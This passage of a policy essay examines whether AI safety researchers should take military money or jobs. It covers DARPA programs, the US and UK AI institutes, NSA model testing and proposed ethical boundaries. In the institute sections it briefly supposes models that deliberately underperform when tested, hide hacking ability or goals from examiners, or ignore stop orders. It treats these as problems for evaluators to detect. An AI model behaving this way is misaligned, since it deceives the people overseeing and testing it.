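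Turner rejects the argument that employees should stay at Google to influence the company. He thinks the Pentagon deal was the clearest test that Google's staff will ever face, and their presence did not win one binding limit. That is strong evidence about this deal, but he also reports that Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract at around the same time, apparently because of an internal ethics review. Employees who stay may have little influence over a general agreement and more over a project that is obviously a weapon.

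Defenders of resignation reply that it informs the public and sets norms for others. Employees can sometimes inform the public without resigning. Turner criticized the Pentagon deal on social media weeks before he left, and a DeepMind colleague, Andreas Kirsch, called himself "ashamed" of it while still employed there. But employees can't always speak freely. When Liguori resigned, she published her employment contract, which barred her from disparaging DeepMind for life. According to Steinhorn, who sympathizes with the union, the company is now looking to change that clause for people who have already signed it. If it does, Liguori will have made it easier for later critics to speak. Joseph Rotblat could not do the same when he left the Manhattan Project, because he was under orders to hide his reasons.

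The evidence on norms is weaker. Google's staff established a norm in 2018 that lasted several years and still worried Pentagon officials in 2026, but it did not survive competition from other AI companies and a government willing to punish refusal. The departures of 2026 have not yet led another company to turn the Pentagon down. Turner worries more about people staying after their employer crosses a line they had publicly drawn, because nobody will then believe their next pledge. He is probably right, so researchers have good reason to sign only pledges they would actually quit to keep.

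For some people, the effects of resigning mattered less than avoiding work they considered harmful. Mayrhofer agreed to stay at Google until the end of August to hand over his projects, but immediately stopped any AI work that could fall under the Pentagon agreement. He wrote that he could not be involved in "proactively harming people", and he would presumably have left even if he had known that Google would replace him the next day.

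## Should AI safety research accept military money?

University researchers usually have to apply for military money, so they can avoid it more easily than engineers whose employer signs a Pentagon contract. But safety research is expensive, and the Pentagon now offers to pay for some of it. A grant for openly published research also seems only distantly connected to weapons, though how distantly depends partly on what kind of research the Pentagon thinks it is funding.

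### How the Pentagon classes research

The Pentagon divides its research budget into numbered categories. Alignment researchers will mostly meet the first three:

| Category | What it pays for | Publication | Expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1, basic research | Study of fundamental questions with no particular product in mind | Normally free | None yet, though later stages may build on it |
| 6.2, applied research | Work toward a recognized military need | Normally free on a university campus, more often restricted elsewhere | A method or component for a known problem |
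| 6.3, advanced technology development | Building prototypes and testing them in the field or in simulation | Often needs approval, and may be classified | A system the military may decide to buy |

The freedom to publish goes back to a 1985 directive in which President Reagan told agencies to leave fundamental research unrestricted unless they classified it. In 2010 the Pentagon applied this policy to basic research (budget category 6.1) and to most applied research (6.2) done on campuses.

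Ownership varies less between the categories than people might expect. Under a 1980 law, the Bayh-Dole Act, universities can generally own what they invent with federal money, and the government gets a free license to use it. The same license covers inventions made with civilian federal grants, so the Pentagon can use those without paying too. (DARPA sometimes negotiates different terms through special agreements.)

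A category describes only one stage of the work, and later stages can fall into other categories. Suppose a university team finds a way to detect when a model's answer is uncertain. Developing the method on public models would be 6.1 research. Adapting it to drone footage would be 6.2, and building it into a prototype drone would be 6.3. A different team might do each step, and the first team might never learn that its method was used in a drone.

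### AICRAFT

AE Studio designed AICRAFT on the theory that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them. The company planned to choose six researchers and lend each a team of engineers for a two-week pilot. Each researcher would spend about four hours on the pilot and receive a $1,000 stipend, while the engineers would put in more than 60 hours. AE Studio could then recommend the best work to DARPA for a three-month extension. The company judged the applications itself and particularly wanted risky ideas that nobody else would fund.

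Researchers were very free to choose a topic, but people in the forum discussion were less sure about what would happen afterward. They asked who would own the results, what researchers would have to do before publishing, and who would decide whether the program grew. One asked which problem the officials had in mind, since making today's language models more reliable is a different goal from controlling systems smarter than people. Whoever decides which work to extend can favor one of those goals without telling researchers what to study.

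Applications closed on March 27, 2026. On May 11 AE Studio still listed AICRAFT among its active research, but its November page, *We do alignment work on neglected approaches*, doesn't mention the project. The company does not appear to have published any results from the pilots.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is much larger. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds much of American university science, and they work closely with CAISI, a government center for AI standards that has since become CAISSI. In June 2026 DARPA published 15 research challenges for the program:

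- Interpretability: finding the internal causes of a model's behavior, tracing failures that build up over many steps, automating explanations, auditing AI agents, and evaluating AI that does scientific research.
- Control: making models verifiably steerable, recording where a system's parts came from, confining agents securely, correcting agents while they run, and designing tests that predict performance in the field.
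- Robustness: coping with corrupted training data, defending against attackers who adapt, protecting groups of agents, securing systems that keep learning, and measuring robustness credibly.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, described projects of up to a year costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. The organizers capped first-round budgets at $1.5 million, with computing paid for separately, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. Each university could submit one proposal, and the project's leader had to be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on it.

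DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request. GovSignals lists MIT, Berkeley and the military academy at West Point among the participants. The first round had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but the website showed no active projects that month. For the second round, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges and a fourth area, AI assurance. In late November the page still gave October 23 as the release date for the next schedule. It is unclear whether any university has received money yet.

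### Is basic research neutral?

One defender of AICRAFT on the forum took the anti-war commenter's objection seriously, and had once refused to take part in an experiment on a living fly's brain in case the fly was suffering. But the defender said AICRAFT was 6.1 (basic) research, which they put in the same category as NSF grants. They argued that even someone who fully shared the commenter's values could oppose the work only if they wanted to halt all basic research on alignment.

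A person can want AI safety research to happen and still refuse to take military money for it, just as a doctor can want a new hospital wing and refuse to let a tobacco company pay for it.

The comparison with the NSF is stronger as an argument about effects. If two teams publish the same method for detecting deceptive models, one with DARPA money and one with a civilian grant, the Pentagon can use both papers, and any increase in military use of AI would be the same. The source of the money then matters only if it changes what people study, who does the work, or what happens next.

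DARPA intends to change what people study. It writes in its list of challenges that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities that are also needed for national security. It hopes AI companies will follow by investing in the same research.

DARPA would probably answer that the research is good for everyone, and most of the 15 challenges could appear on a civilian list. The military influence is clearer in what the list omits. DARPA describes control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent," and none of the challenges is about when a system should refuse an order, so researchers who think refusal is the central problem will find little to apply for.

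NSF, a civilian agency, helped design AI Forge, but that doesn't make the program's grants neutral. NSF says the program is meant to produce breakthroughs in AI for national security.

DARPA is also interested in what happens after the basic research. In its request, DARPA asked universities whether they could support classified work, what partnerships they had with defense contractors, and whether their research had ended up in products or military programs. The path from research to military use can be short. AE Studio, which ran the basic research for AICRAFT, advertises that it develops alignment research into AI systems for national security, and a Pentagon marketplace has approved one of its methods for purchase. Nothing suggests that this method came out of AICRAFT, but AE Studio does sell to the people who might apply the AICRAFT research.

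### Did military money redirect American physics?

Physicists faced this problem on a far larger scale. In the early 1950s the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission together supplied nearly all the federal money for basic physics research. The historian Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that this money turned physics toward techniques and devices the military could use, while physicists still believed they ran their own discipline.

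His main example was the research that led to the maser, a forerunner of the laser that amplifies microwaves. The physicist Charles Townes thought of it in 1951, while in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee on very short radio waves. Although nobody ordered him to invent it, he was thinking about a problem the Navy had good reasons to care about, and the armed services paid for his laboratory.

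Daniel Kevles, another historian, disagreed in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990). He thought Forman's argument assumed that physics had a proper course from which money could divert it. Kevles held that physics is what physicists do, and that in those years they did it as partners in national security rather than its victims. The government also paid for a lot of research with no obvious military use, such as particle physics.

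They disagree partly about what to compare the real history with. Suppose civilian funders would have supported 100 physicists, half of them working on devices, while military money supported 300, two-thirds of them on devices. The share of physicists working on devices rises from 50% to 67%, as Forman would expect, but the number doing other physics doubles from 50 to 100. Whether this counts as redirection depends on the realistic alternative, which could have been the same money from a civilian agency or much less money.

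Forman's worry is probably stronger for alignment than it was for physics, at least in the short run. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and a new program can't produce more in a year. If one spends 20% of their time leading an AI Forge project, that time has to come from something else. This applies less to the project's students and engineers, many of whom might otherwise have worked on something unrelated to safety.

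### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Congress tried to limit the Pentagon's role in university science. Senator Mike Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to pay for more basic research, and his amendment barred the Pentagon from funding any project without "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. A year later Congress loosened the rule to require only a potential relationship, and let the defense secretary judge whether a project had one.

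The Pentagon dropped only a small share of its projects as a result, but it became more cautious. The agency now called DARPA transferred a group of university materials laboratories to the NSF in 1972, and later in the decade it pressed AI researchers for results the military could use. Scientists who had relied on the Pentagon to leave them alone found that the terms of their funding could change even if their research did not.

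Unlike the NSF, the Pentagon can by law fund research only if it relates to military needs or is of potential interest to the department. A researcher with a 6.1 grant may have no application in mind, but an official must think the military could want the results.

### Researchers who refused

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Carnegie Mellon University for Toronto in 1987. He left partly because he didn't want Pentagon money, which then paid for most American AI research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported him through long periods when few people believed in neural networks.

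Hinton's example shows that refusing military money need not ruin a scientist's career, at least if the scientist can find a patient civilian funder. But his refusal did not stop the military from using his ideas. Project Maven relied on neural networks, and Hinton had done as much as anyone to make them work.

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist and a Quaker, made a more typical sacrifice. In the late 1970s he was studying how people and machines form mental maps of their surroundings. He has written that the only agency interested in funding this work wanted cruise missiles that could find their own way to a target. He switched to medical AI and returned to mental maps about ten years later, when other funding had become available. Military money shaped his research even though he refused it, because there was no civilian grant for the topic he had chosen.

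Scientists have also refused military money as a group. In the mid-1980s, thousands pledged not to take money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defense program. The signers included more than half of the faculty at the 20 top-ranked physics departments, but the program still had plenty of applicants. The pledge probably did more to show the public that experts doubted the system than to deprive it of researchers.

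### Is refusal affordable today?

Alignment researchers have more funding options than Kuipers did. The largest recent alternative to military money is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the project's first 60 grants and a new total of £27 million. Its definition of alignment research is broader than DARPA's account of control, since it includes work on AI that avoids harmful side effects.

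Researchers at American universities can get this money. Of the three projects the institute describes in detail, one is by economists at Yale and MIT and another is by physicists at Stanford. The third is by LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, which is working on an AI system designed to have as little agency as possible.

The Alignment Project's grants are hard to win, however. Its first 60 projects were chosen from more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so at most 7.5% succeeded. Even if those projects received the whole £27 million, they would average £450,000 each (about $600,000), less than half the $1.5 million cap in AI Forge's first round. The Alignment Project also has later rounds to fund.

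DARPA expected to make "several" AI Forge awards a year. If it made eight and all 129 institutions applied, about 6% would get one in a year. Researchers who refuse to apply therefore give up a small chance of a large grant, which is a much smaller loss than giving up a grant they already have.

Anyone who wants money with no military connection will find the Alignment Project's funding hard to accept too. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. All three have agreements to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. People who object mainly to a military choosing the research questions can accept this money more comfortably than those who object to any link with weapons. CIFAR, which supported Hinton, also backs the project.

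Refusing military money may also just change who takes which grant. If a strong applicant turns down DARPA and wins a civilian grant instead, someone else misses out on that grant and may go to DARPA. Likewise, a researcher who accepts military money leaves more civilian money for those who object to it. This is a good reason for alignment researchers not to press everyone in the field to make the same choice, unless they think a joint refusal could change DARPA's terms.

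### What to check in the contract

Two grants in the same category can have very different terms. A researcher who is considering military money should settle at least these points before signing:

- Is the work fundamental research, and does the contract say so in writing? Without that, a standard Pentagon clause can require approval before a contractor releases even unclassified information. The clause can also reach subcontractors, which is what universities in AI Forge will be.
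- Can the funder delay a paper, or stop it? Giving officials 30 days to comment is usually harmless. A right of approval lets them bury a result that embarrasses a program.
- Who can use the results? GovSignals says AI Forge projects should release their work under permissive open-source licenses, such as Apache 2.0. This keeps the military from reserving a safety method for itself, but it also means that the researcher can't forbid anyone from using it in a weapon.
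- Who can work on the project? In AI Forge, every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs approval before the team makes its pitch. A professor with mostly foreign students may have to leave some of them out.
- Will military staff join the team? The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a partnership between the US Air Force and MIT, puts Air Force personnel on every project team. They can explain what the military needs, and they can also influence which questions seem worth asking.
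- Can the funder change the question? DARPA plans to revisit AI Forge's challenges every six months, so a twelve-month contract should fix the research plan for its full length.
- Can the funder use the researcher's name? Someone who worries about making weapons work respectable could ask to approve any publicity that mentions them.

The terms of any extension need the most care, because by then it is harder to leave. A team that has hired two postdocs for a year of 6.1 research may be offered an extension under 6.2 or 6.3 that limits publication and directs the work toward a particular weapon. The postdocs' salaries will then depend on accepting. A researcher can prepare by keeping some civilian money in reserve and ensuring that the original contract lets the team publish everything from the first stage even if it turns down the second.

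## Can civilian AI institutes stand between researchers and militaries?

A researcher who takes a military grant has to settle its terms with a defense institution. Civilian AI institutes may let researchers avoid this. These are government bodies outside the military that employ safety researchers or give them grants, test AI models, publish what they can, and pass their findings to security agencies. The researchers can then inform the military without depending on it for their pay.

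Suppose a researcher at a civilian AI institute finds that a new model deliberately performs badly when it detects a test. The institute can tell the company that built the model, publish the method that exposed the problem, and warn the military not to trust the model's scores. A tester inside a drone program might find the same fault but could usually warn only the people who run the program.

But these institutes mostly test general-purpose models, not the systems that militaries build from them. Tests of the commercial version of Claude, for example, would not fully show how the Pentagon's less restricted version behaves. An institute is also unlikely to see what happens when a military connects a model to drone footage and a list of targets.

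### The American institute

A 2023 executive order by President Biden established the US AI Safety Institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. Companies volunteered to let it test their models before release. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the testing focuses on national security risks such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons.

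The institute's future looked doubtful in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety." Axios (2025) reported that the Trump administration was including the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though its main role appeared "more or less the same" to FedScoop. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists its duties, which included evaluating models with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation."

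In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

It has also had trouble keeping a director. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, in April 2026 after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

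### Testing models with the Pentagon

The institute had ties to the military before its name changed. In November 2024, under Biden, it set up a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, which included the Pentagon's AI office, the National Security Agency, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests together and to run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. This work was to cover "conventional military capabilities" as well as nuclear, biological and chemical threats. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

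TRAINS is the clearest American example of the intermediary model, because a civilian institute in the Commerce Department chairs the group and military agencies are members. The institute also had access that most outside researchers lack. In April 2026 Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the NSA and the institute had access to the model, but the civilian agency that protects federal networks did not. It is hard to tell from public documents whether any TRAINS finding has changed how the military uses a model.

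CAISI's most prominent published work includes evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In *CAISI Letter*, addressed to the White House, the Republican senator Budd (2026) praised the institute for finding serious security flaws, so that American businesses could "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms." Such flaws matter whoever made the model, but a researcher who joined the institute to make AI safer was also supplying arguments for one side of a national rivalry.

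### The order of June 2, 2026

By May 2026, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test new models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Trump mostly sided with the spy agencies. The executive order he signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, works in three steps:

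1. Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency create a classified test of how well models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models."
3. Developers of those models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order rules out any mandatory license for releasing a model. It also gives the main decision to a defense institution, the NSA, a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks.

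The order does not mention CAISI. Officials must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST, when they design the process. The order lists several officials for the NSA director to consult when deciding about a particular model, but not the commerce secretary.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that only part of the arrangement is voluntary. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying that a company can decline the program but "can't decline the label," which depends on a classified test that the company can't see or contest. But the order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so the NSA could partly address this objection.

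### How officials carried it out

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the Journal's story. Budd wrote his letter in response to this news, and he wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA and keep publishing as far as possible.

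The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in early August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It still had not released the text in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Officials left open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, out of the American program. In published research, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading open models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. An unreviewed open model could therefore match, at hacking, a model that the NSA reviewed half a year before.

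The NSA has shown strong interest in its new role. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August. He described many conversations with developers but didn't name the developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks did not establish that any company had begun supplying models through the program.

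CAISSI still helps test new models. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the government to build on CAISSI's existing evaluations because CAISSI employs so many of the relevant experts. In October, it joined the NSA and other agencies in issuing guidance on AI incidents (NSA, 2026). The company Scale AI also published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But the reports on how particular models performed have stopped.

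The White House has also drawn CAISSI closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there, which a White House official attributed to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said that by November CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

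### The British institute

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The British institute is much better funded than its American counterpart, CAISI. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which must therefore be around $80 million. If each researcher cost $400,000 a year, including computing, the American budget would pay for 25 people and the British one for 200.

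The British institute also works with security agencies. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. The institute's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security.

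| | United States (CAISSI) | Britain (AI Security Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal home | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Leadership | Acting head since July 2026 | Two directors |
| Security partners | The Pentagon, the NSA and others, through TRAINS | The National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's laboratory |
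| Publications | Guidance and a partner's chemistry test, but no reports on particular models since June 2026 | Comparisons of open and closed models, and research on AI persuasion |

Unlike CAISSI, the British institute still warns the public about the limits of current safety methods. On November 30 it posted its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that these methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

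That day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The letter supported what the prime minister wanted to say, so we can't infer from it whether the institute could publish something he would rather keep quiet. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

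### Does a civilian institute keep research open?

Both institutes are civilian and both work with intelligence agencies, yet only one still publishes its evaluations of particular models. Civilian status evidently isn't enough to keep research open. Whether the country's leaders wanted the results public seems to have mattered more. American officials could stop CAISI's reports with an instruction, much as Hegseth could override the Pentagon's AI principles. A British minister could presumably stop the British institute's reports too, since it is a directorate of the minister's own department.

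Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House could politicize CAISSI's decisions, and that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Others told ABC News that being closer to Trump might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They may well be right, and $10 million is very little for testing the most advanced models. But more money from the White House would also make the center more dependent on it, which can lead to capture.

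Publication matters because outsiders can't check the work without it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith." If the NSA decides that a model falls below its threshold but doesn't publish its work, researchers can't tell whether the model is weak or the test is inadequate.

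### Does "security" crowd out "safety"?

Under the June order, the NSA's label depends only on hacking ability. It would cover a model that hacks extremely well and does as its operators ask, but not one that hacks fairly well and hides its goals from them. An alignment researcher might worry more about the second model.

The narrow test could also miss the hacking ability it is meant to detect, because a model might deliberately do badly on it and avoid the label. Safety researchers know the most about detecting this, so the NSA has a practical reason to want their help.

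The British case is more encouraging. The institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, but it still works on problems that alignment researchers care about, and it leads the Alignment Project. The Cabinet Office also lists AI systems that evade human oversight among the risks the government wants to address. However, Britain narrowed the institute's work by dropping bias, a subject that matters a lot when a military uses AI to decide who looks like a fighter.

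### Work that researchers did not choose

An institute's researchers may end up helping with operations they would have refused to join. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the NSA is experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks. The agency is also evaluating how well the model can find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. For such an agency, a finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking is both a warning and a reason to use the model, and the researcher who made the finding can't control how the agency acts on it.

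Some findings are easier than others for an agency to use in offensive operations. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of network could help an attacker directly, while a report that a model ignores orders to stop is mainly a warning, though the military may use the model more once it is repaired. Researchers who want to work at an institute but avoid offensive operations could ask to study control rather than hacking.

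There is little public evidence about what the staff think. The former officials who described CAISSI's new reporting line stayed anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions. If that fear is justified, the staff may be no freer to object than employees of a defense institution.

A country could avoid some of these problems by keeping military AI outside its institute's remit. Neither the United States nor Britain has done so. The nearest example is the European Union, whose AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The EU's AI Office therefore cannot use the act to regulate a purely military targeting system. A strict separation spares civilian staff from military work but leaves the military to rely on its own testers and its suppliers' claims.

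## Which kinds of involvement are defensible, and what does career advice say?

Keeping civilian institutes out of military work is one way to separate acceptable involvement from unacceptable involvement. People have also proposed boundaries based on what a system does, how close the research is to a weapon, whether the results are public, whether researchers can refuse, and how the government behaves. Most of these would rule out building an AI system that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Two less extreme jobs show where they lead to different answers:

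- A fault detector: a researcher writes software that warns a drone crew when the targeting model is probably wrong, for example because engineers trained it on forests and the drone is now over a desert.
- A classified evaluation: a researcher tests whether a new model hides its hacking ability from examiners, and only people with clearances may read the results.

A researcher who relied on a single boundary might decide like this:

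| Boundary | Fault detector | Classified evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Refuse if warnings count as part of targeting | Accept if officials use the results only for defense |
| Stage of research | Accept until someone builds the method into a drone | Refuse, because the model is a finished product |
| Institution | Refuse at a civilian university | Accept at a civilian institute, refuse at the NSA |
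| Openness | Accept if the method is public | Refuse |
| Right to refuse | Accept if the researcher can stop the handover | Accept if the researcher can leave without penalty |
| The government's conduct | Depends on the war | Depends on whose networks the government wants to attack |

### What the system does

Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues, in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose banning AI that makes nuclear launch decisions, even under human supervision, and "AI generals," which give orders to human soldiers. Language models can invent facts, and people tend to trust them too much when they sound fluent.

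They propose extra oversight for other systems that need machine learning to work and have some autonomous part in choosing targets or advising on lethal force. This would apply even if a person approves each strike, so it would cover target-recommending software that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may miss. A program that plans fuel deliveries wouldn't be covered, even though an army with more fuel can attack more often.

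The fault detector would probably get extra oversight because its warnings affect decisions to kill, but that is hardly a reason for a careful researcher to refuse to work on it. The two conditions help a regulator choose which systems to inspect, which is a different problem from choosing which ones to work on.

Even the ban on nuclear launch decisions leaves a hard borderline case, the warning systems that inform those decisions. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Fujimoto and Benz use the case to argue for human control. A warning system doesn't launch missiles, but its mistakes could start a nuclear war. A researcher who made one more accurate would prevent some false alarms, but might also make officers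 like Petrov less willing to doubt it.

### Stage, institution and openness

The defender of AICRAFT who called it basic research was judging involvement by the stage of the research. This test is easy to apply at the start of a project, but it can favor work whose uses are harder to predict. A general method for detecting errors could end up in any weapon, while a researcher building a detector for one drone can at least ask what the drone is for and who will use it.

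Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want universities and companies to disclose military funding and to keep civilian staff, models, computers and money separate from military ones. They suggest review boards like those that assess biosafety. One of their reasons for separation is that, under the Geneva Conventions' first protocol, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action. Nobody has settled how this applies to AI models and data centers that have both civilian and military uses.

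Defense work can have separate staff and budgets, but separating the models is much harder. Claude Gov was separate from the commercial Claude, yet it drew on the same underlying research. An alignment researcher who improved the commercial model could therefore have improved Claude Gov without any contact with the military.

Requiring all results to be public would keep researchers independent and let outsiders check their work. It would also exclude some useful safety work, because publishing exactly how a model breaks into a network could help criminals do the same. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* offers a partial remedy for the classified hacking test that President Trump ordered in June. It criticizes the order for having whoever sets the standards also check models against them, and would have the Pentagon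 designate federally funded research centers as outside assessors.

A second group of experts could catch technical errors without revealing secrets. But the Pentagon would choose the experts, and many of these centers depend on government contracts, so the experts would be much less independent than "outside" suggests.

### The right to refuse

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* proposes giving institutions a veto over handing research to a military or putting it into use. Triggers would include credible military integration, surveillance of marginalized groups and violations of international law. A committee would decide whether to use the veto, and the process would include appeals and protection against retaliation. Universities could create the veto by rewriting their contracts, and funders could make it a condition of grants.

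*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* uses a simple model to explain why ethics reviews without a veto fail. If *n* people or offices share responsibility for a handover, the share of it that anyone can enforce is *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*, where *α* is the chance that each additional one coordinates with the rest. With the default values of six actors and *α* = 0.95, that is about 13%. Competition between institutions also cuts restraint to 15% of its maximum. The model multiplies these two figures, so even a perfect ethics review prevents only about 2% of the harm.

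For a committee with a veto, the model sets enforceable responsibility at 100% and lets the committee choose the level of restraint, so the veto works by assumption. The model is a clear statement of the argument, but it isn't evidence that a real committee would use its power.

The veto also exempts inquiry and publication. A committee could stop a university from delivering the fault detector to the Air Force, but Air Force engineers could still build one from the published paper. The committee also could not block an evaluation that a government agency runs itself.

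The proposal would give binding votes on these committees to communities harmed by military AI. Their members know things that engineers don't, though they may not agree with one another. Ukrainians who live under drone attack might vote for better air defenses, while people in another war might vote against any help for the army bombing them.

That disagreement is about the conduct of the government a researcher would serve. René Mayrhofer, who left Google over its Pentagon agreement, refused to work for militaries that fight offensive wars. Most people who aren't pacifists probably apply some version of this standard. But software can stay in use after a government's conduct worsens. A detector built for a country defending itself could help the same country invade a neighbor ten years later.

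For the fault detector, the most defensible arrangement is probably for the researcher to publish the general method, help only a military whose current use they can accept, and keep the right to stop if that use changes. For the classified evaluation, someone outside the program would need access to the full results.

### Working on limits

Researchers can also help to limit military AI instead of improving it. Fujimoto and Benz argue for this in four steps:

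1. Arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, through agreements that benefited both sides.
2. Military AI creates new problems that nobody has fully defined, and arms control isn't ready for them.
3. The risks already visible show that diplomats need new approaches and new technical tools.
4. AI researchers must therefore take a leading role in arms control research.

They illustrate the lack of verification tools with the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model would escalate a war.

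Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to work out which parts of a military model inspectors could see, such as its weights, code, training data or logs. They also suggest monitoring the computing power that militaries use for AI. They expect computing power to be a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally, but nobody has tested this. Their expectation seems doubtful for drones, which can carry only small models.

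Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge weaknesses in the first step of their argument. Decades of talks have not produced an inspection system for biological weapons, and they expect military AI to be even harder to verify. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They concede that "the timing for AI arms control may not be now," and point to confidence-building measures as an alternative. The last step of their argument also goes too far, because a shortage of technical tools shows that diplomats need researchers' help, but not that researchers should lead.

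The political obstacles may be larger than the technical ones. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Helen Toner, who runs the think tank CSET, said that the US and Chinese governments "are barely talking at all." She said that when they met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, the US sent some of its best AI policy people, while China sent diplomats who specialized in the United States and knew almost nothing about AI. Researchers can't fix that with a better inspection tool. But tools take years to develop, and Matthew Meselson spent six years making his case against biological weapons before a president was ready to act on it.

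Simmons-Edler and colleagues would start with rules for testing. They reason that AI weapons fail in ways that older rules don't cover, that AI researchers understand these failures best, and that rules written without their help will therefore be vague. For example, they complain that the Pentagon's directive does not define how much a model must change before the military has to retest it.

One proposal is for a voluntary group of countries to agree on tests and keep revising them. Each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, which protects secrets but also lets a government in a hurry test less strictly. The group might coordinate audits, though the countries that most need auditing could decline to join.

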